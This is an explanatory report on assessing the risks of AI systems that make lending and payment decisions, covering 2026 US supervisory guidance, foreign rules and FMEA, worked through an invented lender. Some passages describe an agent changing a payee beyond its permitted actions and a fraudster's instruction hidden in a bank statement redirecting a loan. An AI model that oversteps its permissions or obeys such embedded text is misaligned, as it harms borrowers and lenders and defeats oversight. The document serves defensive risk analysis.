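# Risk assessment of AI systems that make economic decisions

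## What a risk assessment of an economic AI system has to do

In a risk assessment of an AI system, assessors work out what losses the system could cause, how they could come about, how likely and how large they are, and what the operator should do about them. They do this before the system goes into use and repeat it while the system runs. Economic AI systems score borrowers, set prices, decide insurance claims and benefits, trade securities and send payments. Some only supply a number to a person who makes the decision, while others make the decision and move the money without human involvement.

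The assessment has to cover the whole system, not just the model. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, point out that a model in a real product works alongside other models, datasets and user interfaces, and that executives, developers, users and regulators all affect the results. A system can pay the wrong person even if its model predicts default very well.

### Loss, hazard and risk

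Safety engineers have precise terms for what can go wrong, and most of them also apply to economic decisions. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, defines a loss as the loss of something that stakeholders value. Its examples include loss of human life, damage to reputation and leaked information, but anything that any stakeholder finds unacceptable can count. By this definition, a sound business suffers a loss when a lender wrongly turns it away, even though that loss never appears in the lender's accounts.

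A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Leveson and Thomas use a nuclear power plant to explain the difference between hazards and losses. The plant's engineers cannot control the wind and probably cannot move the nearby city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material. The release is the hazard, and the deaths downwind are the loss. Similarly, a lender cannot control recessions, but it can control how much it lends to firms that could not survive one.

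| Field | Hazard | Bad conditions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | The lender has money out to firms that can repay only in good times | A recession | Defaults for the lender, insolvency for borrowers |
| Insurance | Valid claims lie unpaid past the promised date | A policyholder has no savings | A family cannot repair its house |
| Benefits | An agency's records show debts that people do not owe | People lack the old payslips to contest them | They repay money they never owed |
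| Pricing | A shop lists goods far below cost | Resellers notice overnight | The shop sells at a loss or breaks its word |
| Trading | A firm holds positions larger than its capital can bear | Prices move against it | The firm fails |
| Payments | Money leaves for accounts whose owners nobody has verified | An owner is a thief | The payer's money is gone |

The benefits row describes a case like Robodebt, the Australian scheme that claimed false debts from welfare recipients. The trading row describes one like Knight Capital, a US broker whose software sent a large number of unintended orders to the market in 2012.

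People often make two mistakes when they write down hazards. The first is to name a broken part. Leveson and Thomas argue that "brake failure" is a cause of a hazard rather than a hazard, and an analyst who starts from it will overlook other ways of reaching the same state. "The language model misreads a bank statement" has the same fault. The second mistake is to name a state that the system needs in order to do its job. An aircraft in flight could crash, but it has to fly to do its job, so being in flight is not a hazard. For the same reason, "the lender has lent money" is not a hazard.

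Risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international safety standard. It also cites an older formula by Kaplan and Garrick with three parts: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. In finance, risk often means uncertainty about returns, including unexpected gains, but here it covers only losses.

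A risk assessment has to list each possible loss with its own likelihood and size. Keeping only the product of the two would hide how large a single loss can be. A lender that loses $20,000 every day and one that loses $7.3 million once a year have the same average loss, but a single loss may bankrupt the second.

### Scoring models and agents

A scoring model is a statistical model that turns data about a case into a number. In credit, the number is usually a probability of default. An insurer may score a claim for signs of fraud, and a payment company may do the same for a transfer. US bank supervisors, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, use the broader term "model". The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) limits this term to complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data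 into estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules that are not based on such theories.

An agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out steps by itself. It might read a claim file, ask the policyholder for a missing invoice, and pay the claim. An assessor can check a scoring model by comparing each score with what later happened, but an agent takes a series of actions, any of which could cause harm, and the series can differ from case to case. The OCC excludes generative and agentic AI from its guidance because it considers them too new and fast-changing.

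Banks call the risk of loss from a wrong or wrongly used model "model risk". The Federal Reserve's current *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* refers to adverse financial consequences. Its earlier *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) referred to adverse consequences in general and gave financial loss as one kind. The earlier wording fits the engineers' idea of loss better, since some of the effects of a bad credit decision on people are not financial.

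### An invented lender

The steps of an assessment are easier to follow on a single case. The lender below is invented, and so are all its figures.

The lender makes loans to small businesses and receives 10,000 applications a month, each with supporting documents such as bank statements. An agent reads the documents, and a scoring model estimates the probability that the business will default. The agent then approves or refuses the application, and if it approves, it sends the payment. Two automatic safeguards check approvals. A consistency check, which is an ordinary program, tests whether the figures in an application agree with one another, and a second language model reviews the agent's decision. A loan officer handles the cases that the automatic process refers to her.

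| Quantity | Normal value |
|---|---|
| Applications a month | 10,000 |
| Approvals a month | 6,000 |
| Average loan | $20,000 |
| Money lent a month | $120 million |
| Money lent a day, in a 30-day month | $4 million, in 200 loans |

Small error rates matter at this volume. If one approval in a hundred went to a business that did not exist, the lender would pay out 60 such loans a month, or $1.2 million. The daily figure is roughly what the lender has at stake for each day that a serious fault goes unnoticed.

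### The steps in order

An assessment of this lender has seven steps.

1. Define the use. The lender writes down what the system decides, about whom, and how much money it can move without a person. It also draws a boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise putting inside it whatever the designers have some control over. For the lender that means the agent, the scoring model, both checks, the loan officer and the payment connection, but not the applicant or the economy.
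2. Find the hazards, and the routes by which each could arise and do harm. Touzet and colleagues call this scenario building. A complete scenario names the initiating event, the conditions it needs, the events in between, the points where a safeguard may hold or fail, and the final harm. One scenario for the lender starts with a forged bank statement. The agent reads income that does not exist, the scoring model returns a low probability of default, both checks pass the application, the payment goes out, and the borrower disappears.
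3. Gather evidence on each link in those routes. For the scoring model the lender may have years of repayment records. For the agent it probably has test results, a few incidents, and the judgement of people who know the technology.
4. Estimate the chance and the size of each loss. Where the evidence is too thin for numbers, the assessor can use ranked categories.
5. Decide. The lender can launch the system, launch it with limits, redesign it or drop it.
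6. Control what remains, with spending limits, human review, monitoring and a way to stop the system.
7. Account for the decisions: keep records, give reasons to the people concerned, and put mistakes right.

Assessors can easily get the early steps in the wrong order by starting with whatever they can already measure. Touzet and colleagues find this habit in current work on AI risk, where the choice of what to quantify depends more on the available measurements than on a causal account of harm. They are particularly critical of treating a model's test score as a measure of risk, when it is only an input to the assessment. Knowing that an agent reads 99 documents in 100 correctly is of little use to a lender unless the lender also knows which documents the agent misreads, whether a check would catch the error, and how much an uncaught error costs.

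The decision in step five requires judgment as well as numbers. Touzet and colleagues treat the tolerable level of risk as subjective and leave it to policymakers. They also warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. If an estimate of "0.3% a year" is based on three experts' guesses, the lender should say so when recording it.

In practice the steps form a cycle. An incident in the second month may reveal a hazard that nobody listed, and the assessor then goes back to step two.

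### Where the methods come from

Most of the techniques for steps two to four come from weapons, spacecraft and reactors. The oldest is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists how each component can fail and what follows. According to IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, the US military developed it in the 1940s and wrote it down as a procedure in 1949, though Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, notes that accounts differ on the year and the inventor. The fault tree came later. It is a diagram that traces one unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that would produce it. In early work on the Minuteman missile, that event was a launch that nobody had ordered. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written for the missile around 1963, credits the idea to a September 1962 study by Bell Telephone Laboratories.

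Putting numbers on such diagrams was not always welcome. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that an early Apollo estimate of the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back was so low that NASA gave up on such calculations and relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident of 1986. Nuclear power adopted such calculations sooner. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees, together with event trees, which work forward from an initial event to its possible outcomes.

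These methods worked less well once systems included software, because such a system can cause a loss even when every part does what its designers specified. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices worked as specified and disabled the rental cars on board. The ferry service stopped until tow trucks arrived. In the early 2000s Leveson proposed a model of accidents that includes such cases, and she and Thomas built system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) on it. Analysts use STPA to look for harmful decisions in a structure of controllers and feedback.

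Banks developed their practice separately from engineers. The OCC issued guidance on credit scoring models in 1997 and, with the Federal Reserve, on models in general in 2011. A single new document replaced both in April 2026. The banks' practice is strong in checking statistical estimates against outcomes, a weakness of the engineers' practice, but it has dealt less with machines that act.

Jackson and colleagues doubt that the classical engineering methods suit language models without considerable adaptation. Those methods assume that analysts can list in advance the ways a system can fail, but a language model can fail in a way that hides the error in its output. They write about catastrophic misuse, but a lending agent that writes a fluent but false summary of a bank statement poses the same difficulty.

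### What sets economic decisions apart

When an airliner crashes, the airline and the passengers both lose, and nobody disputes the loss. Rismani and colleagues observe that system safety developed around cases like this, while the harms of AI systems are often contested and depend on context. Economic decisions divide the losses among parties who want different things. The invented lender can lose the $20,000 if it approves a loan it should have refused, but only the profit on the loan if it refuses one it should have approved. The business that is wrongly refused may lose a season's stock. A stricter threshold reduces the losses from bad loans but increases the losses from wrongful refusals. An assessor who counts only the lender's money will therefore favour refusals, so the stakeholders have to be listed before the losses.

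The lender's decisions also determine what it can learn. It finds out whether a business repays only if it lends to that business, so the 4,000 applications it turns down in a normal month produce no repayment records. If the scoring model wrongly rates florists as poor risks, the lender refuses them, and the next version of the model, built from the lender's own records, has no florist repayments to correct the mistake. Pricing and trading systems have similar problems. A shop sees demand only at the prices it has charged, and a trader's large order moves the market price, which the trader then treats as new information.

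Older hazard analysis does not easily accommodate feedback loops. Leveson and Thomas list the absence of such loops among the assumptions that allow an analyst to study components separately and then combine the results. In a fault tree, the analyst has to cut any loop, and Stamatelatos and colleagues explain how to do so properly. But in the florists' case the loop sustains the error, so an analysis that cuts it has to cover that mechanism elsewhere.

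Finally, people gain by deceiving these systems. Boeing's plan for the Minuteman assumed that failures occur at random, which is reasonable for a relay but not for a forged bank statement. Touzet and colleagues use the example of phishing, where an attacker who has failed a hundred times has learned from each failure, so an estimate that treats the attempts as independent will be too low. For the lender, suppose that one forgery in a thousand gets past every check. If forgers never learned, 1,000 forged applications would produce about one bad loan. But a forger whose application succeeded now knows which template works and can send it again under other names, and every copy may pass until somebody changes the checks. The one-in-a-thousand figure was correct for the forgeries the lender had tested, but it doesn't predict how many later ones will pass.

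## Defining the use and deciding how much scrutiny it needs

An assessment begins with a written statement of what the system is for. Without one, a tester who finds the system doing something odd cannot tell whether it has broken a rule. The lender then enters the system in an inventory and gives it a risk tier, which decides how much scrutiny and control the use gets.

### A purpose statement that can be tested

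A purpose statement such as "The agent helps to assess small-business loans" is weak because it describes an ability without ruling anything out, so no test could show that the agent had gone beyond it. In its November 2026 framework for bank examiners, the OCC suggests setting testable boundaries. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), lists what a statement may cover: what the system is and is not designed to do, who or what may start it, which data and systems it may access, which actions it may take alone, and when it must abstain or ask a person.

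For the invented lender's agent, the statement might look like this.

| Part | Wording | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Approve or refuse business loan applications; pay each approved loan once, to the account named in the application | Match every payment in the log to one approved application |
| Forbidden actions | Change a payee, alter loan terms, quote fees to applicants | Submit documents that invite each action, and count the attempts |
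| Data | The applicant's documents and score, and no other customer's records | Try to open another customer's file with the agent's credentials |
| Spending limits | $50,000 a loan and $5 million a day | Request a payment of $50,001 |
| Referral | Send the case to the loan officer if a document is unreadable, a check fails or the loan exceeds the limit | Plant such cases and see whether each one reaches her |
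| Suspension | Stop all payments once the daily limit is reached | Rehearse it with dummy payments |

The lender should build the spending limits into the payment connection as well as the agent's instructions. A language model may misread an instruction, or follow a contrary one that a fraudster has hidden in a bank statement, but the connection would still reject any payment over the limits.

The daily limit is $5 million, a quarter above the normal $4 million. Without it, a fault that made the agent approve every application could lead it to pay out about $6.7 million a day. But the limit would not stop a small, steady loss. Sixty loans a month to businesses that do not exist come to two a day, or $40,000, which is too little to stand out from the normal variation. The lender needs other controls to catch slow faults like this.

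An action outside the stated purpose can be risky even when it turns out well. Suppose an applicant mistypes an account number, and the agent finds the right one on a bank statement and pays the loan there. The borrower is happy and the lender has lost nothing, but the agent has changed a payee, and a forger could use the same behaviour to redirect someone else's loan. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) points out that, under the OCC's framework, an examiner may treat such an action as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. The law firm advises banks to check whether they can compare the log of a system's actions with the list of actions it was allowed to take.

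A scoring model needs a purpose statement too, although it takes no actions. The Federal Reserve advises developers to start with one, because the purpose guides their choice of data, method and tests. It also recommends further analysis before a bank puts a model to a new use. For example, the lender might want to set interest rates with a score it built for approving loans. Approving loans mainly requires the model to rank safe applicants ahead of risky ones, but setting rates requires accurate default probabilities. A model can rank applicants well while estimating every default probability at half its true value.

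### The inventory

An inventory is a list of every AI system and model in use or under development. Mayer Brown describes entries that link each use to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fallback arrangements. Each use gets its own entry, so a language model that reads bank statements and also answers customers' questions is listed twice.

Firms easily miss AI systems they never chose to buy. A supplier can add an AI feature to a lender's existing accounting software under a contract that predates the feature. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports that the law firm Polsinelli advises banks to catalogue these embedded features along with the tools they are still considering. The supplier may also rent its model from another company. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026)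 warns that a bank may depend on such a company without a contract with it, and stays accountable for the results.

The inventory's provider column helps identify systems that could make the same mistakes. If the lender's agent and the second language model that reviews it both run on the same company's model, they may misread a forged statement in the same way. Two separate risk assessments would not reveal this, but the inventory would show that both systems have the same provider. The Federal Reserve likewise asks banks to consider models in aggregate, including their shared data and assumptions.

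An entry also needs a person's name. *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, asks whether banks could name, without first making a phone call, the person (not a committee) accountable for each agent in a critical process.

### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises banks, jointly issued new guidance on model risk. Banks know it as OCC Bulletin 2026-13 or SR 26-2. The OCC withdrew the 1997 and 2011 guidance, a handbook booklet for examiners, and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering.

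The new guidance ties scrutiny to a model's materiality, which depends on its exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio. Purpose is what the model is used for and how important that use is. The Federal Reserve generally considers models used to manage financial risk or meet regulations riskier than others. A bank considers materiality together with the model's inherent risk, which is higher when the model is more complex, makes more assumptions or uses weaker data.

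The lender's scoring model is highly material because it affects all $120 million of monthly lending and because it exists to control credit losses. A model that forecasts help desk calls would be immaterial, so the lender could simply list it, monitor its performance, and watch for changes that would make it matter more.

Materiality in this sense refers to the bank's exposure. If florists are a small part of the bank's business, a scoring model that wrongly refuses all of them creates little exposure. A lender that wants its tiers to reflect all the losses on its list has to add the effect on customers separately.

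The guidance is much less demanding than its predecessor. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compares the two. The old guidance was aimed at banks with at least $1 billion in assets, while the supervisors expect the new one to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely on many models or complex ones. The supervisors also narrowed the definition of a model and cut much of the detail on how to validate one.

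The three supervisors' model guidance is also not binding. They say they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply, although they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI, but in a footnote the supervisors tell banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. For six and a half months, that footnote was most of what the guidance contained about systems like the lender's agent.

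### The OCC framework of November 2026

The OCC addressed such systems on 4 November 2026, when it issued a supervisory framework with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. Following an executive order, the US government now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", so the framework also covers ordinary chatbots. The OCC groups sixteen components under six pillars and places human control and cybersecurity under two pillars each.

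| Pillar | What the examiner considers | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What follows if its output or action is unfit | Risk classification |
| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human control; model risk management; data governance; privacy; compliance; cybersecurity |
| Oversight | Who watches it and who answers for it | Governance; human control; performance monitoring; reporting |
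| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure, recover and put it right | Operational resilience; cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Testing; documentation; vendor risk; internal audit |

The framework is a resource for examiners and creates no requirements. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Its wording is permissive throughout, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) nevertheless describes it as a guide to what examiners may ask about, so banks have good reason to read it.

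The OCC's central idea is that controls should grow with the consequences of failure or misuse. It suggests classifying a use by those consequences, by the transfer of agency (how much power to act the bank has handed over) and by the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication does not decide the class, so a simple rule-based program that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

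To make this concrete, the framework has four illustrative tiers, which Crowell & Moring set out with examples.

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly, partly or fully by itself; hard to reverse; large effect on customers or money | Autonomous payments; real-time credit decisions; releasing fraud holds |
| 2, high | Acts directly under active monitoring, or weighs heavily in a decision | AI-assisted underwriting; messages that an agent sends to customers |
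| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible | Summaries of documents for credit memos; assisted research |
| 4, low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | Internal productivity tools; general questions from staff |

To decide how much scrutiny a use needs, an examiner can consider the seven factors Steptoe lists: decision consequences, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance. Explainability matters partly because a lender may have to tell applicants why it refused them, as Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) notes. Provenance means where the system comes from, including whether the bank built it or relies on a supplier.

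According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC prescribes neither a formula for combining the factors nor a fixed set of controls for each tier. A bank that builds its own formula should be wary of averages. For example, an agent that makes large, irreversible payments may average out as moderate over seven factors because it handles little sensitive data, provides clear explanations and comes from a trusted supplier, although none of these strengths would make the payments recoverable. It is safer to let consequence, reversibility and autonomy set a minimum tier that the other factors can only raise.

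Any scheme with four classes also groups together very different uses. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) cites credit ratings before the financial crisis as a warning. Investors and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low risk, whether it was ordinary corporate debt or a slice of a pool built from other securitised debt. In the OCC's scheme, a small lender's credit agent and a large bank's trading agent can both be "critical". The lender can use the tier to decide how much scrutiny to apply, but it still needs the list of losses with their likelihoods and sizes.

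### Tiering the invented lender

Suppose the lender is a national bank, so the OCC supervises it. Its agent can approve and pay out a loan without human involvement, and a payment to a fraudster is hard to recover. The agent belongs in Tier 1 both for its credit decisions and for its payments.

The lender could lower the tier by restricting the agent's permissions, without changing the language model. If the agent only recommended a decision and the loan officer approved each loan before payment, the use would resemble AI-assisted underwriting, in Tier 2. If the agent only summarised documents and the officer made the decision herself, it would resemble the summaries in Tier 3. Adding permissions could raise the tier. As Steptoe points out, a change in an agent's authority can alter its risk even if the model stays the same, so the lender should repeat the tiering step whenever it gives the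 agent a new permission.

A lower tier must reflect how people actually review the agent's decisions. The lender receives about 333 applications a day, so one loan officer working eight hours would have less than a minute and a half for each. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* stresses the OCC's view that a reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject an action, and that clicking a button may not amount to oversight. The lender should therefore keep the agent in Tier 1 or hire more loan officers.

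A single loan decision falls under two US documents. The principles of April 2026 apply to the scoring model because it is a statistical model, neither generative nor agentic. The agent and the second language model fall mainly under the framework of November. The consistency check is a fixed set of rules, so it doesn't count as a model under the April definition.

The lender makes $1.44 billion in loans a year, so even if no borrower repaid anything for five years, its loans would total $7.2 billion, far below the $30 billion threshold. The April guidance may therefore have little bearing on the scoring model in practice, unless the lender's dependence on models counts as significant exposure.

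The division matters most where one component passes its output to another. Suppose the agent reads a monthly income of $9,000 as $90,000. The scoring model correctly calculates a low probability of default from the wrong figure, and the lender approves a loan that the business cannot repay. A validator who tests the scoring model on clean repayment records will miss the error, and so will an examiner who compares the agent's actions with its purpose statement, because the agent stayed within its permissions. Both documents leave room to catch the error, since the Federal Reserve counts input quality as part of a model's risk and Morrison Foerster lists interdependencies among the OCC's possible tiering factors, but someone has to check what the agent passes to the scoring model. The simplest remedy is for the lender to put the whole loan decision, including the scoring model, in Tier 1 with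 one named owner.

### Europe, the United Kingdom and Singapore

The consultancy CRA (2026) describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. The European Union's AI Act names particular uses and attaches duties to them. Its high-risk list includes AI used to assess the creditworthiness of natural persons, except to detect financial fraud, and AI used to assess risk and set prices for natural persons in life and health insurance. Motor and home insurance are not on the list. If the invented lender operated in the EU, a loan to a sole trader could bring its system under the Act, while a loan to a limited company probably would not.

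Article 9 of the Act requires a risk management process over the whole life of a high-risk system. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must also take account of monitoring results after launch, adopt measures against the risks, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Unlike the American guidance, this duty is binding, and it concerns harm to people more than the soundness of a bank. It does not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027.

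The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for model risk, Supervisory Statement 1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. The regulator expects these banks to tier their models by materiality and complexity. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative output, so it can cover a language model that writes a judgement as well as a model that estimates a default probability. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for AI in all financial institutions, including generative AI and agents. Each firm would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. The same guidelines would then cover both the lender's scoring model and its agent.

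### Flexible guidance or a gap

Supporters of flexible guidance argue that fixed rules would be out of date almost at once, as in American Banker's opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026). Suppliers update their models continuously and users find new tasks for them, so fully validating them before launch is nearly impossible. Strict rules could also keep banks from using AI to defend themselves while attackers use it freely. And a bank's existing legal duties apply whether or not a guideline mentions agents.

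Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, also argues that examiners have usable tools without new rules. In October 2026, before the OCC's framework appeared, two unnamed people told Reuters that all three federal supervisors were asking banks what limits they place on AI systems, how they approve and monitor actions, and whether they can audit an agent's decisions (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

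Critics think all this imposes too few obligations. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts the federal agencies, which had spent the year leaving agentic AI outside their guidance, with attorneys general who wanted Congress to do the opposite. The November framework partly answers this complaint by giving examiners a structured set of topics to raise about agents, but it lacks force. Two days before its release, new standards took effect at the OCC and the FDIC for a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that a bank has to address. According to Crowell & Moring, an examiner can now issue one only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. An examiner who found the lender's agent changing payees could raise the problem, but might have no grounds for formal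 criticism until the practice threatened the bank's finances or broke a law. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked the regulators to withdraw such policies because of AI-related risks.

The two sides largely agree on what good practice involves. The flexible approach works if banks write the purpose statements and keep the inventories without being required to. It is weakest for losses that fall on customers, because these may never become a material financial risk to the bank. For those losses, the bank's incentive has to come from consumer and fair-lending law.

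Supervisors have not settled the matter. In April they announced a joint request for information on banks' use of AI, but in July CRA still described it as planned. The FDIC published a separate request in late November, with 45 days for replies. *FDIC Eyes Potential Overhaul Of Bank IT Exam Practices* (Hill, 2026) describes it as a comprehensive review of how the agency examines technology risks, so it covers more than models or agents. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC asks how examiners can tell unsafe adoption of a technology from properly controlled experimentation. The invented lender could offer evidence of control by starting its agent on 20 loans a day, setting a $400,000 daily limit in the payment connection, and naming an owner who reads the log.

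## Listing how each component can fail

Once the lender has defined what its agent may do, it can look for ways the system could cause a loss. The simplest method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team examines the system one component at a time.

### Filling in the table

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes FMEA in seven steps. Here is how they would apply to the lender's payment connection.

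1. List what the component has to do. The payment connection has to send each approved loan once, to the right account, within the daily limit.
2. Write down its failure modes, the particular ways in which it can fail. It could send a loan twice, send it to the wrong account, or ignore the limit.
3. Trace the effect of each failure mode and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Find the cause and score how often it occurs, again from 1 to 10.
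5. List the existing checks and score how hard the failure is to detect, from 1 to 10.
6. Multiply the three scores to get the risk priority number (RPN), which can be anything from 1 to 1,000.
7. Choose actions, starting with the highest numbers, and score the failure modes again afterwards.

The detection score is easy to get backwards. A 10 means the checks would almost certainly miss the failure, and a 1 means they would almost certainly catch it. Rismani and colleagues' list has this scale backwards, so better checks would raise the score.

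One person rarely knows enough to fill in every column. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, advises drawing the team from several departments. The lender might bring together the engineer who built the payment connection, a fraud investigator and the loan officer.

The table below shows six rows they might write, with invented scores for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A full FMEA can have hundreds of rows. The agent's document reading has its own rows because it is a separate job from deciding and paying.

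| Component | Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Existing check | S | O | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Approves referred cases without reading them | Loans go to businesses that cannot repay | Too many cases for one person | Monthly review of a few files | 5 | 7 | 8 | 280 |
| Scoring model | Rates sound florists as poor risks | Florists cannot buy stock, and some close | Few florists in the repayment records | Yearly comparison of refusals by trade | 7 | 4 | 9 | 252 |
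| Agent | Changes the payee | A thief receives the loan | An instruction hidden in a bank statement | Second language model | 6 | 3 | 7 | 126 |
| Document reader | Reads $9,000 as $90,000 | A business gets a loan it cannot repay | Blurred scan | Consistency check | 5 | 6 | 4 | 120 |
| Document reader | Misspells the applicant's address | Staff correct a letter | Poor handwriting | Applicant confirms the address | 2 | 10 | 3 | 60 |
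| Payment connection | Repeats payments, past the daily limit | The lender runs out of money | Faulty software update | Alert on the account balance | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |

The same event can belong in different columns, depending on the component. A misread income is a failure mode of the document reader and a cause of error for the scoring model. The team has to decide which component a row is about before filling in the rest, or it will count one failure twice.

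Preventing the cause of a failure lowers its occurrence score, and a better check lowers its detection score. Severity usually falls only if the lender changes the design. For example, if the lender kept no more than $5 million in the account that the payment connection draws on, a faulty update could still empty that account, but the lender would survive.

### What the ranking hides

The last two rows both have an RPN of 60, although one failure is a nuisance and the other would put the lender out of business. This happens because the RPN multiplies the scores as if they were quantities, when they are only ranks. Correcting a letter might cost $10, and runaway payments could cost more than $5 million, over 500,000 times as much. The severity score for runaway payments is only five times that for the letter, so a high occurrence score for the letter easily makes up the difference.

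Carmakers had the same problem. In 2019 the US Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook. According to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), it replaced the RPN with an "action priority". The team looks up its three scores in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. If the result is High, the team must act or write down why the existing controls are enough. It should do the same for Medium, and it may leave a Low as it is. SAE International (2021) added the method to its own FMEA standard, J1739.

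Barsalou condensed the handbook's table into a single matrix, which gives these results.

| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 120 | High |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 | Low |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 60 | Low |

The new method separates the first two rows, which the RPN treats as equal. But it gives the lender's runaway payments the same Low rating as its misspelt addresses, because even a severe failure is rated Low if it is rare and the checks usually catch it. Raising the occurrence score for the runaway payments from 2 to 4 would move them straight from Low to High. With a new system, the team would have little evidence for choosing between those two scores.

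A rule from the previous automotive method handles this case better. It required attention for any failure mode with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020). The lender should keep that rule alongside whichever ranking it uses.

Barsalou also compared the two rankings on 10,000 simulated combinations of scores, spread evenly from 1 to 10. A team that acted on every RPN of 100 or more would have acted on 5,141 of them, while 3,199 had a High priority. That team would have passed over 249 High-priority combinations whose RPN was below 100. Because the scores were simulated, he could compare the workload and order of the two rankings, but not which one prevents more failures.

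Both methods also depend on whose loss the team counts. Practitioners interviewed by Rismani and colleagues wanted an FMEA to state who suffers each effect, and asked how far they should protect the company's interests rather than those of users or society. In the florists' row, the lender loses only some profit, so it might score the severity as 2. The RPN would then be 72 and the action priority Low. Counting the florists' losses gives a severity of 7, an RPN of 252 and a High priority. The simplest solution is to give the lender and its customers separate severity columns and rank by the higher score.

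### Where the method suits an AI system

FMEA works well for the ordinary software around a model. A credit bureau's feed can return nothing, an old record, or an amount in cents when the lender's program uses dollars. Engineers can list these failures in advance, find their causes, and build a check for each.

They can list known weaknesses of the model in the same way. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia, adapted FMEA to AI models that drive cars. It started from the standard prompts that software engineers use to think of failures, such as "incorrect value" and "missing value", and matched them to typical failures of AI models. For example, an invented pedestrian is an incorrect value, while a training dataset from before e-scooters became common has a missing value, so the car may not recognise an e-scooter. The lender could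 use the same prompts. Its agent might invent a deposit that is not on the bank statement, or fail to recognise a new kind of payment service as a source of income.

Systems with several language models need rows for the handovers between models as well as for each model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. They propose six failure modes for groups of agents within one organisation. The table applies these failure modes to the lender, assuming it splits its agent into a reader, a decider and a payer and keeps the second language model as reviewer.

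| Failure mode | What happens | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Agents build on another agent's mistake without questioning it | The decider approves a loan because the reader added a zero to the income |
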